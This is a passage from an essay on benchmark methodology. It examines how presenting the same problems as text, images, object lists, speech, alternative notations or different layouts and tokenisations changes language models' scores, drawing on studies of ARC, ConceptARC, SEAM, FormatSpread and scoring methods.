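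The last check needs some care because people may re-encode a problem for themselves. When Larkin and Simon gave people a written description of three pulleys, two weights and some ropes, everyone they observed sketched it on paper. People given ARC puzzles as integers might colour in the grid. If they can then solve the puzzle, the integers probably haven't lost anything important, even if the work takes much longer. The tester should allow paper when checking for lost information and record whether people used it.

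Testing each version on people is meant to find versions that are ambiguous or impossible. Equal scores among people would not prove that the versions are equally hard for a model. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had ten people try each game and accepted it only if at least two completed every level. Applying a similar minimum to each encoding separately would catch a puzzle that people can solve in colour but not in another form.

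### Object lists

Lists of objects are difficult to judge because they can pass the decoding check and still give away part of the solution. This small puzzle is modelled on one that Xu, Khalil and Sanner (2022), in *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, use to explain the problem:

```
before        after
🟦🟦🟦🟦      🟦🟦🟦🟦
⬛⬛🟦🟦      ⬛🟥🟦🟦
⬛⬛⬛⬛      ⬛🟥🟥⬛
⬛🟥🟥⬛      ⬛⬛🟥⬛
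⬛🟥🟥⬛      ⬛⬛⬛⬛
```

The red cells look like one square in the first grid. The second grid shows that they are two columns, each of which rises until it hits something blue. A list could describe the red cells in the first grid in either of these ways:

```
one object:    red, 2 wide, 2 tall, top at row 4, column 2

two objects:   red, 1 wide, 2 tall, top at row 4, column 2
               red, 1 wide, 2 tall, top at row 4, column 3
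```

Both descriptions decode to the same grid, but only the one with two objects shows that the columns can move separately. Discovering this is most of what makes the puzzle hard. Other ARC puzzles need other groupings. *Generalized Planning for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024), which describes another puzzle-solving program, includes a puzzle where the only reasonable choice is to join cells that share a side.

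Xu, Khalil and Sanner designed ARGA to handle this variety. It turns each grid into a graph of objects, using several definitions of an object, and then searches for a series of operations that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. Working with whole objects seems to make the search much shorter. On 160 object-based puzzles, ARGA solved 57 and examined about 7,500 possibilities on average before finding a solution. The winner of the 2020 ARC competition, which searched through grids instead, solved 64 and examined about 2.2 million. The programs also differed in other ways, such as ARGA's use of the examples to rule out some operations in advance, but without that feature ARGA still examined only about 12,100.

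ARGA also produced the object lists for GPT-4 in the 2023 study by Xu and colleagues, using whichever grouping best suited the solution. The results are old, but they still show how hard it is to interpret a gain from object lists:

| Puzzles | Cell by cell | Object list |
|---|---|---|
| 50 selected ARC puzzles | 13 | 23 |
| All 400 ARC training puzzles | 81 | 97 |
| 149 puzzles from Mini-ARC, a smaller version | 35 | 45 |

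The main result was that GPT-4 improved from 13 to 23 solved puzzles out of 50. Xu and colleagues had chosen these puzzles because ARGA could already solve them, so they knew that each one had a grouping that led to the solution. On the full training set, GPT-4 solved only 16 more of the 400 puzzles. If ten of those came from the selected 50, it gained six on the other 350.

The lists could have removed a perceptual obstacle or solved part of the problem for GPT-4. There is good evidence that they removed an obstacle, since the large gap between horizontal and vertical bars nearly disappeared. GPT-4's explanations also improved. Xu and colleagues judged its reasoning correct for 3 of the 13 puzzles it solved cell by cell and for 20 of the 23 it solved from lists, so the lists apparently helped it find the actual rule. It still failed 27 of the 50 puzzles after ARGA had done the grouping,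 which shows that grouping was not its only difficulty.

Xu and colleagues' one-row puzzles suggest that the lists also did some of the work. In a single row, the cells of an object are already next to each other in the text, so there is no vertical direction to lose. Lists still made a large difference on some types of puzzle:

| One-row puzzle | Cell by cell (of 50) | Object list (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
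| Move a block three cells | 12 | 49 |
| Recolour objects by size | 14 | 40 |
| Mirror | 10 | 13 |
| Recolour by odd or even size | 16 | 13 |

This is probably because the lists include measurements. ARGA records the size of each object, so the model no longer has to count cells to recolour objects by size. Counting may have been an obstacle for GPT-4 that has little to do with reasoning, but ARC is meant to draw on the ability to count small numbers and see objects. People also seem to spend much of their effort on the objects. Xu, Khalil and Sanner cite a finding that half of the phrases people use to explain how to solve ARC puzzles are about detecting objects.

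A score from object lists is therefore reasonable evidence of how well a model reasons about objects that someone else has identified. It shouldn't be reported as a score on ARC, because ARC test takers are supposed to identify the objects themselves. Giving a model more information does not always raise its score, though. When Xu and colleagues added the relations between objects to their best lists, GPT-4's result fell from 23 to 16.

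To measure how much the grouping contributed, a tester can add a list that uses one fixed rule for every puzzle, such as joining all cells of the same colour that share a side. A short program can apply this rule without looking at the "after" grids or searching for a solution. In the puzzle with the red columns, it would list one red square, and the model would have to discover that the square can be split. The gain from the original grid to this list would show how much the model benefits from having simple shapes identified and measured. Any further gain with ARGA's chosen grouping would show how much it benefits from ARGA's search for the solution.

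## Giving the same problems as pictures, text, sound and notation

Once two versions of a set of puzzles have passed such checks, a tester can measure how much the encoding changes the score. The best experiment is a *crossed design*, in which every test taker gets every problem in every encoding. If a model gets 100 puzzles as text and a different 100 as pictures, a ten-point gap may only mean that the picture puzzles were harder problems. If it gets the same 100 both ways, the tester can rule that out and also see which puzzles the model solved in only one form.

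Testers usually split people into two groups so that nobody sees the same puzzle twice. One group sees the odd-numbered puzzles as text and the even-numbered ones as pictures, and the other group sees the reverse. Every puzzle then appears in both encodings, and every person works with both.

Everything except the encoding should stay the same: the problems, the form of the answer, the reasoning budget, the tools and the number of attempts. This is difficult because the same condition can help one encoding more than another.

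### ConceptARC as text and as pictures

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared text and pictures on ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles designed to be easy for people. ConceptARC covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for 480 tasks in total.

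Three reasoning models attempted all 480 tasks as rows of digits and as images, with and without the ability to run Python code. They had one attempt at each task, and had to return the output grid together with a statement of the rule. The human scores come from an earlier study, in which people saw the puzzles as pictures and drew their answers in an editor. These are the percentages of correct grids:

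| | Text | Images | Text, with Python | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3 | 6.7 | 67.9 | 18.1 |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium effort | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium effort | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | not tested | not tested |

These models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the figures are weak evidence of what models can do now. They still show how much the other conditions affect the size of the gap.

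The gap between o3's text and image scores also depends on the reasoning budget. When o3 went from low to medium effort without Python, its text score rose by nearly nine points and its image score fell by one, which widened the gap from 61.6 points to 71.5. Testing at only one setting would therefore give a misleadingly precise figure for the gap.

Access to Python made a large difference to o3's score, but only with images. The models often used computer vision libraries to recover the grid, in effect re-encoding the picture themselves, so a score with Python is a poor measure of how well the model interprets images.

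Every condition required the answer as a grid of digits, which probably favoured text. A model given digits can copy most of them into its answer, while a model given a picture has to work out the size of the grid and translate every colour into its number. Beger and colleagues found mistakes in both steps. With images and Python, o3 scored 53% on the counting tasks, where the answer is often a single row or column, and people scored 61%. On the "clean up" tasks, which require copying most of a large grid, o3 scored 23% and people scored 89%.

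The marking rules also affected the gap between text and image scores. Beger and colleagues first rejected grids that did not follow the requested format, for example because the model had put brackets around the rows. When they re-marked the same answers and accepted such grids, Claude's text score without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5% while its image score stayed at 5.2%, which widened the gap by 12 points.

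One attempt per task is enough for an overall percentage but not for a claim about a particular puzzle. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the text tasks three times, the overall scores were stable, but Claude was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the tasks. Claude might therefore have failed a second text attempt at many of the puzzles that it solved as text and failed as pictures. Testers need to run each version several times to find out which puzzles depend on the encoding.

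### The rules behind the answers

The models' stated rules provide a second measure of how well they understood the puzzles. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a pile. Given the text version, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but only because of how the colours happened to be numbered.

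Beger and colleagues sorted the rules by hand into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit them. When o3 received the problems as text and could use Python, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule from the last two groups. For people the figure was about 7%, although another 19% of their rules were too unclear to classify. Four annotators independently classified a sample of 192 rules and agreed 85% of the time on average, so the sorting involves some judgement but is reasonably reliable.

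With images, the models often stated the right rule and then produced the wrong grid. Combining the published breakdown of rules with the scores gives the percentage of all 480 tasks for which each model stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct. All the models had Python here:

| | Text: correct grids | Text: intended rules | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
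| o3 | 75.6 | 57 | 29.2 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46 | 5.8 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57 | 6.9 | 14 |

o3's grids score 46 points lower with images than with text, but its rules score only 17 points lower. Claude's two gaps are much closer to each other, at about 48 points for grids and 43 for rules.

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate a model's competence when the input is text and understate it when the input is an image. The claim about images holds for all three models. The claim about text holds for o3 and Gemini, but Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced a correct grid.

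The encoding is partly responsible for rules like Gemini's, because digits give the colours an order that the task doesn't have. People might take the same shortcuts if they saw digits, but Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. In a preliminary experiment on ARC-AGI-1, they replaced the ten digits with punctuation marks and similar symbols. GPT-5.2's scores over two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%, which suggests that the model had come to depend on the usual digits.

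Newer models also seem to understand ARC puzzles less well than their scores suggest. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public ARC puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to use the puzzle's rule in five other ways, such as writing a program for it, spotting pairs of grids that break it, and working backwards from an output to a possible input. The share of puzzles on which a model succeeded at all five was 25 to 52 percentage points below its ordinary score. Part of that drop comes from requiring all five successes, since a model with an independent 90% chance on each would achieve this only 59% of the time.

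### Whether newer models still do worse with images

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of the same concepts, does not answer this question because it gave puzzles to language models only as text. It used 1,600 newly generated puzzles, a hundred for each ConceptARC concept. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids but solved all ten test grids for only 23% of the puzzles, so even with text it often failed to apply a rule consistently.

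There is better evidence from ordinary exam questions that researchers turned into images. The simplest method is to print the question in black on a white background. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, did this with mathematics problems and with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, did it with several question sets, including the larger GPQA main set and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Some of their results, in per cent:

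| Model | Questions | Text | Image of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPQA main set | 81.3 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPQA Diamond | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GPQA Diamond | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | GPQA Diamond | 76.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | GSM8K | 95.8 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | 93.6 | 30.7 |

GPT-5.2 does almost equally well with both formats, while the small Qwen3-VL-8B loses two thirds of its score on GSM8K. On the mathematics problems Lau and colleagues used, the three newer models lost only two or three points, but they were already close to the maximum. Gemma's score fell from 96.7% to 94.0%, so its errors nearly doubled.

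A model may reason less on one encoding than another even when its reasoning budget is the same. Qwen3-VL-8B, whose score fell sharply on images, gave answers to the GSM8K problems that averaged 617 characters for text and 32 for images, because it mostly stopped writing out the steps. Sun and colleagues then trained it on its own correct text solutions, paired with images of the questions. Its image score on GSM8K rose to 92.7%, so the original gap was largely due to a habit that training could change.

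Sun and colleagues also found that scores depend on the kind of image used to present text. Changing the font or swapping the colours of text and background moved some scores by up to 38 points, and a handwriting font lowered scores the most. On questions about scientific articles, nearly every model scored higher with images of the original pages than with plain text. GPT-5.2 scored 77% with page images and 52% with text. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because models see many such documents in training. Testers who report that images lowered a score should therefore specify what kind of images they used.

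Another method keeps most of the question as text and replaces some of the words with pictures. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) did this to 1,516 multiple-choice questions, for example by showing a picture of playing cards in place of the word "cards". All 42 models tested did worse with the pictures. The loss ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for the older InternVL2-8B, and averaged 10 points for reasoning models and 26 for the others.

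These losses probably overstate the difficulty models have with images. Hua and colleagues kept only questions that another model had answered correctly as text, which favours the text version. The pictures also leave out some information. Two people who chose the word for each picture from four options were right about 90% of the time. A typical question has four or five pictures, so a person with that accuracy would misread at least one picture in about four out of ten questions, assuming the mistakes are independent. When Hua and colleagues replaced each word with an image of the written word instead, the loss was much smaller.

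In 2026 most models still did somewhat worse with images, but for the strongest ones tested the gap on printed questions was only a few points. None of these experiments presented grid puzzles as pictures, where a solver has to read the colour of hundreds of cells, or included the models that led the rankings at the end of the year. It is therefore unclear whether those models still score 5% on ConceptARC images, or how much of the gap remains, if any.

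### Two notations for one problem

Printing a question as an image mainly tests whether a model can read and then reason as usual. A tester may instead want to know whether it can use a diagram. In several fields, people already have both a standard diagram and a standard text notation for the same thing. IsoBench, a benchmark from 2024, was an early attempt to use such pairs. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, built a larger one with 3,200 multiple-choice questions on chess, chemistry, music and graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. These small examples show the text notations:

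```
chess       4k3/8/8/8/8/8/4P3/4K3 w - - 0 1
chemistry   CCO
music       C E G c
graph       0 1 0
            1 0 1
            0 1 0
```

The first is a chess position with two kings and a white pawn. Letters stand for pieces, numbers give the count of empty squares, and slashes separate the rows. CCO is ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. The music is the melody C, E, G and the C above. The table of zeros and ones describes three points in a chain, with a 1 wherever two points are joined. The other version of each question shows a chessboard, a structural diagram, a musical staff or a drawing of the network.

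These pairs, like any others, need to be checked for information that only one version gives. In chess notation, the "w" means that White moves next. A picture of the board does not show this, so the question has to supply it or avoid depending on it. A drawing of a network adds information because it must place the points somewhere, and the shortest route may be obvious in a tidy layout but hard to find in a tangled one. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that perfect equivalence is an ideal, and report that their results hold when they alter the images.

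Of the 21 models they tested, 18 did better with the text notation. The three exceptions all scored 35% or less with either form, where guessing would give 25%. A selection of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Text notation | Diagram | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 82.7 | 57.8 | 81.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3 | 59.1 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
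| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.3 | 35.0 | 35.9 |

The last column shows that a second encoding can lower a model's score even when it adds no information. GPT-5 gained five points from seeing the diagram beside the text, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost six. A tester therefore can't make a test fair just by supplying every encoding at once.

Tang and colleagues gave every model each question both as text and as a diagram, so they could also count how often a model's two answers matched. GPT-5's matched 62.7% of the time. If its successes with text and with diagrams were unrelated, and its wrong answers fell evenly on the three wrong options, the figure would be about 53%. If it could solve with text everything it could solve with a diagram, and gave the same wrong answer whenever it failed both versions, the figure would be about 83%. The actual figure is much closer to 53%, so GPT-5 must solve a fair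 number of questions with the diagram but not with text, which separate averages for the two encodings would not show.

A model's drop in score on one set of images also poorly predicts its drop on another. Hua and colleagues compared eight models that had taken both their test and SEAM. Models that scored high on one test tended to score high on the other, but the sizes of their drops were uncorrelated. Eight models are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to measure a model's "image penalty" once and subtract it from its other scores.

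### Spoken and written questions

Both versions of SEAM's music questions are written notation, so they involve no sound. A tester can compare spoken and written versions of a reasoning test by recording someone reading the questions aloud, but this may change the problem. Someone who hears "x squared plus one over two" cannot tell whether to divide the whole sum by two or only the one. A table of numbers becomes a long list, and the listener cannot look back up a column.

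A crossed design for speech should therefore have at least three versions of each question:

- The original written question.
- The exact words of the recording, typed out.
- The recording itself.

A drop in score from the first version to the second comes from rewording the question so it can be spoken, while a drop from the second to the third comes from the sound. Without the second version, a tester could mistake a problem caused by an ambiguous script for a problem with how the model processes audio.

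A voice assistant that has to reply within a second or two has less time to reason than a text model that can work for several minutes, so comparing the two products mixes the effect of speech with the effect of having less time. To isolate the effect of speech, the tester should use the same model, give it the same time to reason in each condition, and ask for a typed answer every time. Human test-takers also need a rule about replaying the recording, because they can reread a page as often as they like.

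### Where pictures help

Despite the poor results with images, some of the most successful small ARC solvers treat the puzzles as pictures. An early attempt, *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2024), adapted a standard image-recognition network and fed it one cell at a time. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) reports that this network could learn individual training puzzles but could not solve new ones.

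Hu and colleagues' own network, VARC, solved new puzzles, scoring 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1. A combination of several such networks scored 60.4%, about the same as the average person. VARC learned only from ARC-style puzzles, and it trained briefly on each new puzzle's examples before attempting it. It has only 18 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, while large language models have billions.

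Most of its success came from assumptions that suit pictures. Hu and colleagues added these one after another:

| Version of the network | Score |
|---|---|
| Cells in a single line, as in text | 26.8% |
| Each cell has a row and a column | 43.0% |
| The network reads small patches that can span several cells | 45.4% |
| Training also shows the grids in shifted positions | 48.3% |
| Training also shows the grids at different sizes | 54.5% |

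The largest gain comes from restoring the vertical direction that text loses. However, when Hu and colleagues gave the final network only one-dimensional positions again, its score fell by just 3.5 points. The other features can apparently make up for much of the loss.

VARC receives the colour number of each cell, laid out in two dimensions, so its input has the precision of text and the geometry of a picture. It never has to recognise a colour, so it does not contradict the finding that models misread images. This suggests that much of the trouble with ordinary images comes from extracting the cells. A tester can avoid that step if the test is not meant to measure it.

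VARC's results are hard to compare with those of language models, which usually attempt a new puzzle without extra training. Mondorf and colleagues trained VARC on the three examples from each of their new puzzles, and it solved 17.6% of the test grids, compared with 63.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. With 24 examples per puzzle, VARC solved 77.4%, but the language models had only three. Picture-like input helps a small network, but the network still needs data.

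Pictures may also help language models with part of a puzzle. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* splits the work into finding the rule and applying it, and varies the encoding at each stage. These are the percentages solved on 400 ARC puzzles:

| Model | Rule found from text, applied to text | Rule found from pictures, applied to text | Rule found from pictures, applied to pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
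| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

o4-mini solved 12 more of the 400 puzzles when it used pictures to find the rule, and 82 fewer when it used them to apply the rule. The loss is far too large to be chance. The gain is small, although all three models showed one.

Pictures also helped with a third stage, checking the answer. Three rounds of correction raised o4-mini's score from 42.25% to 43.25% when it reread its text answers, and to 44.75% when it looked at pictures of them. GPT-4o gained half a point from checking with text and nearly four from checking with pictures.

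The models tested on ConceptARC also had trouble applying a rule to a picture, but the results don't support the idea that pictures are better for finding the rule. All three models stated the intended rule more often when given text. One possible reason for the difference is that *Think Visually, Reason Textually* showed the models the examples again as text when they applied the rule, so they could correct a rule based on a misread picture. It also judged a rule by whether it led to the right grid, not by whether it captured the intended idea. Giving the same models both sets of puzzles and judging the rules both ways could settle the disagreement.

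For now, the safest conclusion is that text is better when every cell of the answer has to be exact, and that a picture sometimes helps a model identify the overall layout. Banwait's one-off maze comparison fits this pattern, since the model had to locate the walls but not write out the board.

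## Varying layout and tokenisation within text

A tester who chooses text still has to choose headings, punctuation, line breaks and labels for the answer options. People hardly notice most of these details, but they can change a model's score. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured their effect on the models of the time, mainly from the Llama 2 and Falcon families. Each row below changes one kind of detail, and the braces mark where the text goes:

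| Detail | First version | Second version | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colons | `passage:{} answer:{}` | `passage {} answer {}` | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Spaces | `Passage::{} Answer::{}` | `Passage:: {} Answer:: {}` | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| List labels | `Sentence[I]- {}` | `Sentence[A]- {}` | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Capitals | `COMMENT: {} ANSWER: {}` | `comment: {} answer: {}` | 61.4% | 71.4% |

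In the first row, the model had to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype. Guessing would score about 25% if the four were equally common, so a score of 4.3% is worse than chance. The colons probably pushed the model towards a label that was rarely right.

Most changes mattered less than these examples. Across 53 tasks, about one in nine changes to a single detail moved the score by five points or more.

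Many tests also show the model a few solved examples first, separated by some character. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. The gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but it averaged 69.3% over all 30, so the question mark was an outlier. Telling the model which character separated the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14 points.

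### FormatSpread

Sclar and colleagues built a tool called FormatSpread to measure how much layout alone can change a score. It first generates formats with the same meaning, using a small grammar in which a format consists of fields, each with a heading, a separator and a place for the text. The tool can change the separators, spacing, heading capitalisation and list label style, but not the wording. If the original format uses the same separator twice, both copies change together.

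The *spread* is the score in the best format minus the score in the worst. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers, so FormatSpread treats the formats like slot machines with unknown odds:

1. Start with a wide range of plausible accuracies for each format.
2. Draw a random value from each format's range.
3. Test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and use the results to update its range.
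4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then look for the worst format in the same way, always testing the one with the lowest draw.

The method soon stops testing unpromising formats. With 51,200 answers, it came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the same number of answers evenly between the formats missed by about four points. Improving a format one detail at a time would not have worked well, because when Sclar and colleagues changed one detail and then another, both changes moved the score in the same direction only about a third of the time, as would happen by chance.

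With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The commonly quoted figure of 76 points is the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 formats, and a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B reached 88 points. Trying more formats can only widen a spread, so a reported spread means little without the number of formats tried.

The same formats did not suit every model, so a tester could not fix one good format for all of them. A format that beat another with one model also did so with a second model only 56 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The choice of format could therefore decide a close comparison. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format.

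### How tokenisation changes a problem

Some changes of layout also change the tokens a model receives. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. Common strings therefore become one token and rarer ones become several. GPT-3's tokeniser, for example, had single tokens for some three-digit numbers but not for others.

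Suppose the question is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". A tokeniser might cut the word into three pieces and replace each with a number, such as these invented ones:

```
str     aw     berry
412     87     9053
```

The number 9053 doesn't show that its token contains two r's. The model must have learned each token's spelling in training, and it must then add the counts, 1 + 0 + 2. If the tester types s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y instead, each letter will usually get its own token, and the model can count the r's directly.

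Whether the hyphens are fair depends on what the test measures. People can see the letters in a printed word, so the hyphens give the model roughly what a person already has in a counting test, but they would give away the answer in a spelling test. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) cites earlier findings that separating letters helped models sort words by their second letter, and that larger models had less trouble with spelling.

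Their own experiment was on addition. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and their tokeniser cut long numbers into threes from the left. People who write numbers with commas group the digits from the right. Here is one sum grouped both ways:

```
from the left        from the right

  830|208|0             8|302|080
+ 352|945|6          +  3|529|456
-----------          ------------
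 118|315|36            11|831|536
```

When the digits are grouped from the right, each pair of matching tokens adds up to one token of the answer. The last tokens add up to 536, the middle tokens to 831 and the first tokens to 11. Grouping from the left means the model has to add across token boundaries to get the same sum. The first tokens, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, but the answer's first token is 118. The remaining 2 becomes a 3 after a carry and is the first digit of the next token, 315.

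Singh and Strouse could not send tokens directly to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they put commas in the numbers to make the tokeniser group the digits from the right. On 90 sums, each preceded by eight solved examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

The gain is unlikely to come from commas being the usual way to write large numbers, because "#" and "$" worked about as well. Commas also give the model more tokens, and therefore more computation, before it finishes its answer. To test whether this explained the gain, Singh and Strouse added separators that kept the grouping from the left, as in 830,208,0, and these did not help.

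The pattern of GPT-3.5's errors also suggests that the grouping caused them. If the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, both groupings worked about equally well. If the answer was longer than both numbers, as in the example, accuracy with groups from the left fell to about 8%. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, where the second token begins, was wrong. The number of carries made little difference.

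The model could also convert the numbers itself. When the solved examples showed it how to repeat the sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. A tester who used only plain digits would have underestimated how well it could add.

The gap narrowed in a later version of GPT-4 and widened again in GPT-4 Turbo. Some other models of the period, including Llama 2, tokenised each digit separately, so GPT-4 and Llama 2 received the same plain-digit sums in different encodings. A tester comparing such models should run the sums with and without commas.

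### Graphs, tables and boards

Data with a structure of its own, such as a network, leaves the tester with larger choices. Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk like a Graph*, wrote networks of 5 to 20 points in nine ways. Three of them look like this for a small network:

```
edge list     (0, 3) (1, 2) (1, 3) (2, 3)

by node       Node 0 is connected to node 3.
              Node 1 is connected to nodes 2, 3.
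              Node 2 is connected to nodes 1, 3.
              Node 3 is connected to nodes 0, 1, 2.

friendship    Anna and David are friends.
              Brian and Clara are friends.
              Brian and David are friends.
              Clara and David are friends.
```

All three describe the same connections. These are the scores of PaLM 62B, a Google model from 2022, when it received no solved examples, in per cent:

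| Question | Edge list | By node | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which nodes are connected to this one? | 19.8 | 53.8 | 4.0 |
| How many connections does this node have? | 12.4 | 25.0 | 11.2 |
| How many nodes are there? | 18.8 | 15.6 | 23.0 |
| How many connections are there in total? | 14.0 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Are these two nodes connected? | 45.8 | 39.6 | 46.6 |
| Is there a cycle? | 71.6 | 68.8 | 82.0 |

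The largest gain, from 19.8% to 53.8%, came because the list by node has the whole answer on one line, while the edge list scatters it across several pairs. In Simon's terms, the two lists are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent. A short program that copies the right line would answer every such question correctly, so with the list by node, this question mostly tests whether the model can find a line.

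The yes-or-no questions show much less. About 82% of the networks contained a cycle, so a model that always said yes would have matched the best score in the last row. A model that always said no would have beaten all three scores for whether two nodes were connected.

Which encoding works best also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Fatemi and colleagues added examples solved step by step, PaLM's score for counting a node's connections rose to 71.2% with the edge list and 75.0% with the list by node, but only to 14.6% with friendships. They suggest that numbered nodes help when the answer is also a number.

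Tables present a similar choice. A spreadsheet export gives the column headings once, so a model that reads "Ida,3,31" has to count commas to tell that 31 is her age. JSON, a common data format, can repeat the heading beside each value, as in "age: 31", which makes the value easy to identify but takes more tokens. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison of plain text, JSON and two other formats for instructions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was best in every case, and GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to the choice.

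In the standard notation for chess positions, a row with only a king on it is `4k3`, or `....k...` written out in full. The short form saves space, but the reader has to add up the empty squares to find the king's column.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

A model may understand a question equally well in two formats but answer in different forms, which the scoring program handles differently. One common automatic scoring method checks whether the model's written reply contains the expected answer. Another, *likelihood scoring*, does not use a written reply and instead takes as the answer the option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

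The stereotype task from the start of this section shows how much this can matter. Sclar and colleagues scored the same two formats in both ways:

| | With colons | Without colons |
|---|---|---|
| Option with the highest probability | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Start of the written reply | 61.2% | 33.2% |

The better format under one scoring method is the worse one under the other. Neither format is simply easier for the model to understand.

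In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring explains much of the sensitivity that earlier researchers found. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates, which varied the wording, the option labels and the way of asking for an answer. A language model, shown the question and the correct answer, then judged whether each reply meant the same as that answer.

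On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with likelihood scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point with the judge. The judge also made the rankings of four open models much more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation between rankings from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

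On a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's, so a judge is not always necessary. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports the argument with 140,000 answers from four models, in which differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on whether a program could read the answer.

Some limits of this explanation are visible in the results of Hua and colleagues. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the judge raised the correlation between rankings only from 0.15 to 0.50. When people checked a sample of answers from each benchmark, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. An average can stay stable while many individual answers change, because the gains and losses cancel out.

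Their comparison also changes two things at once on multiple-choice questions. Likelihood scoring uses the probabilities of fixed options, while the judge grades the model's written reply. Some of the improvement may come simply from letting the model write an answer. Scoring cannot explain the results on addition, because a sum with the wrong fourth digit is wrong under any scoring method.

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, compared scoring directly with other choices. Twelve open-weight models answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations, which combined six orders of the options, several prompt formats and both ways of scoring. The models averaged about 75% in the standard configuration. The share of questions they still got right after changes of one kind was:

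- 60% across all the orders of the options
- 40% across the prompt formats
- 31% across the scoring methods

Scoring had the largest effect, but changing the order of the options also affected the results. This is good evidence of an effect beyond scoring, because reordering the options leaves the labels and the form of the answer unchanged. Part of the loss may come from questions on which a model was guessing, since a question counted only if the model answered it correctly in all six orders.

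One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the configuration. A tester who saw only the lower score would badly underestimate the model's ability.

### Reasoning models in 2026

Models that reason at length before answering seem to depend much less on the layout of ordinary exam questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with three different prompts. Shuffling the answer options left its score at 98.7% and changed whether it was right on only five questions.

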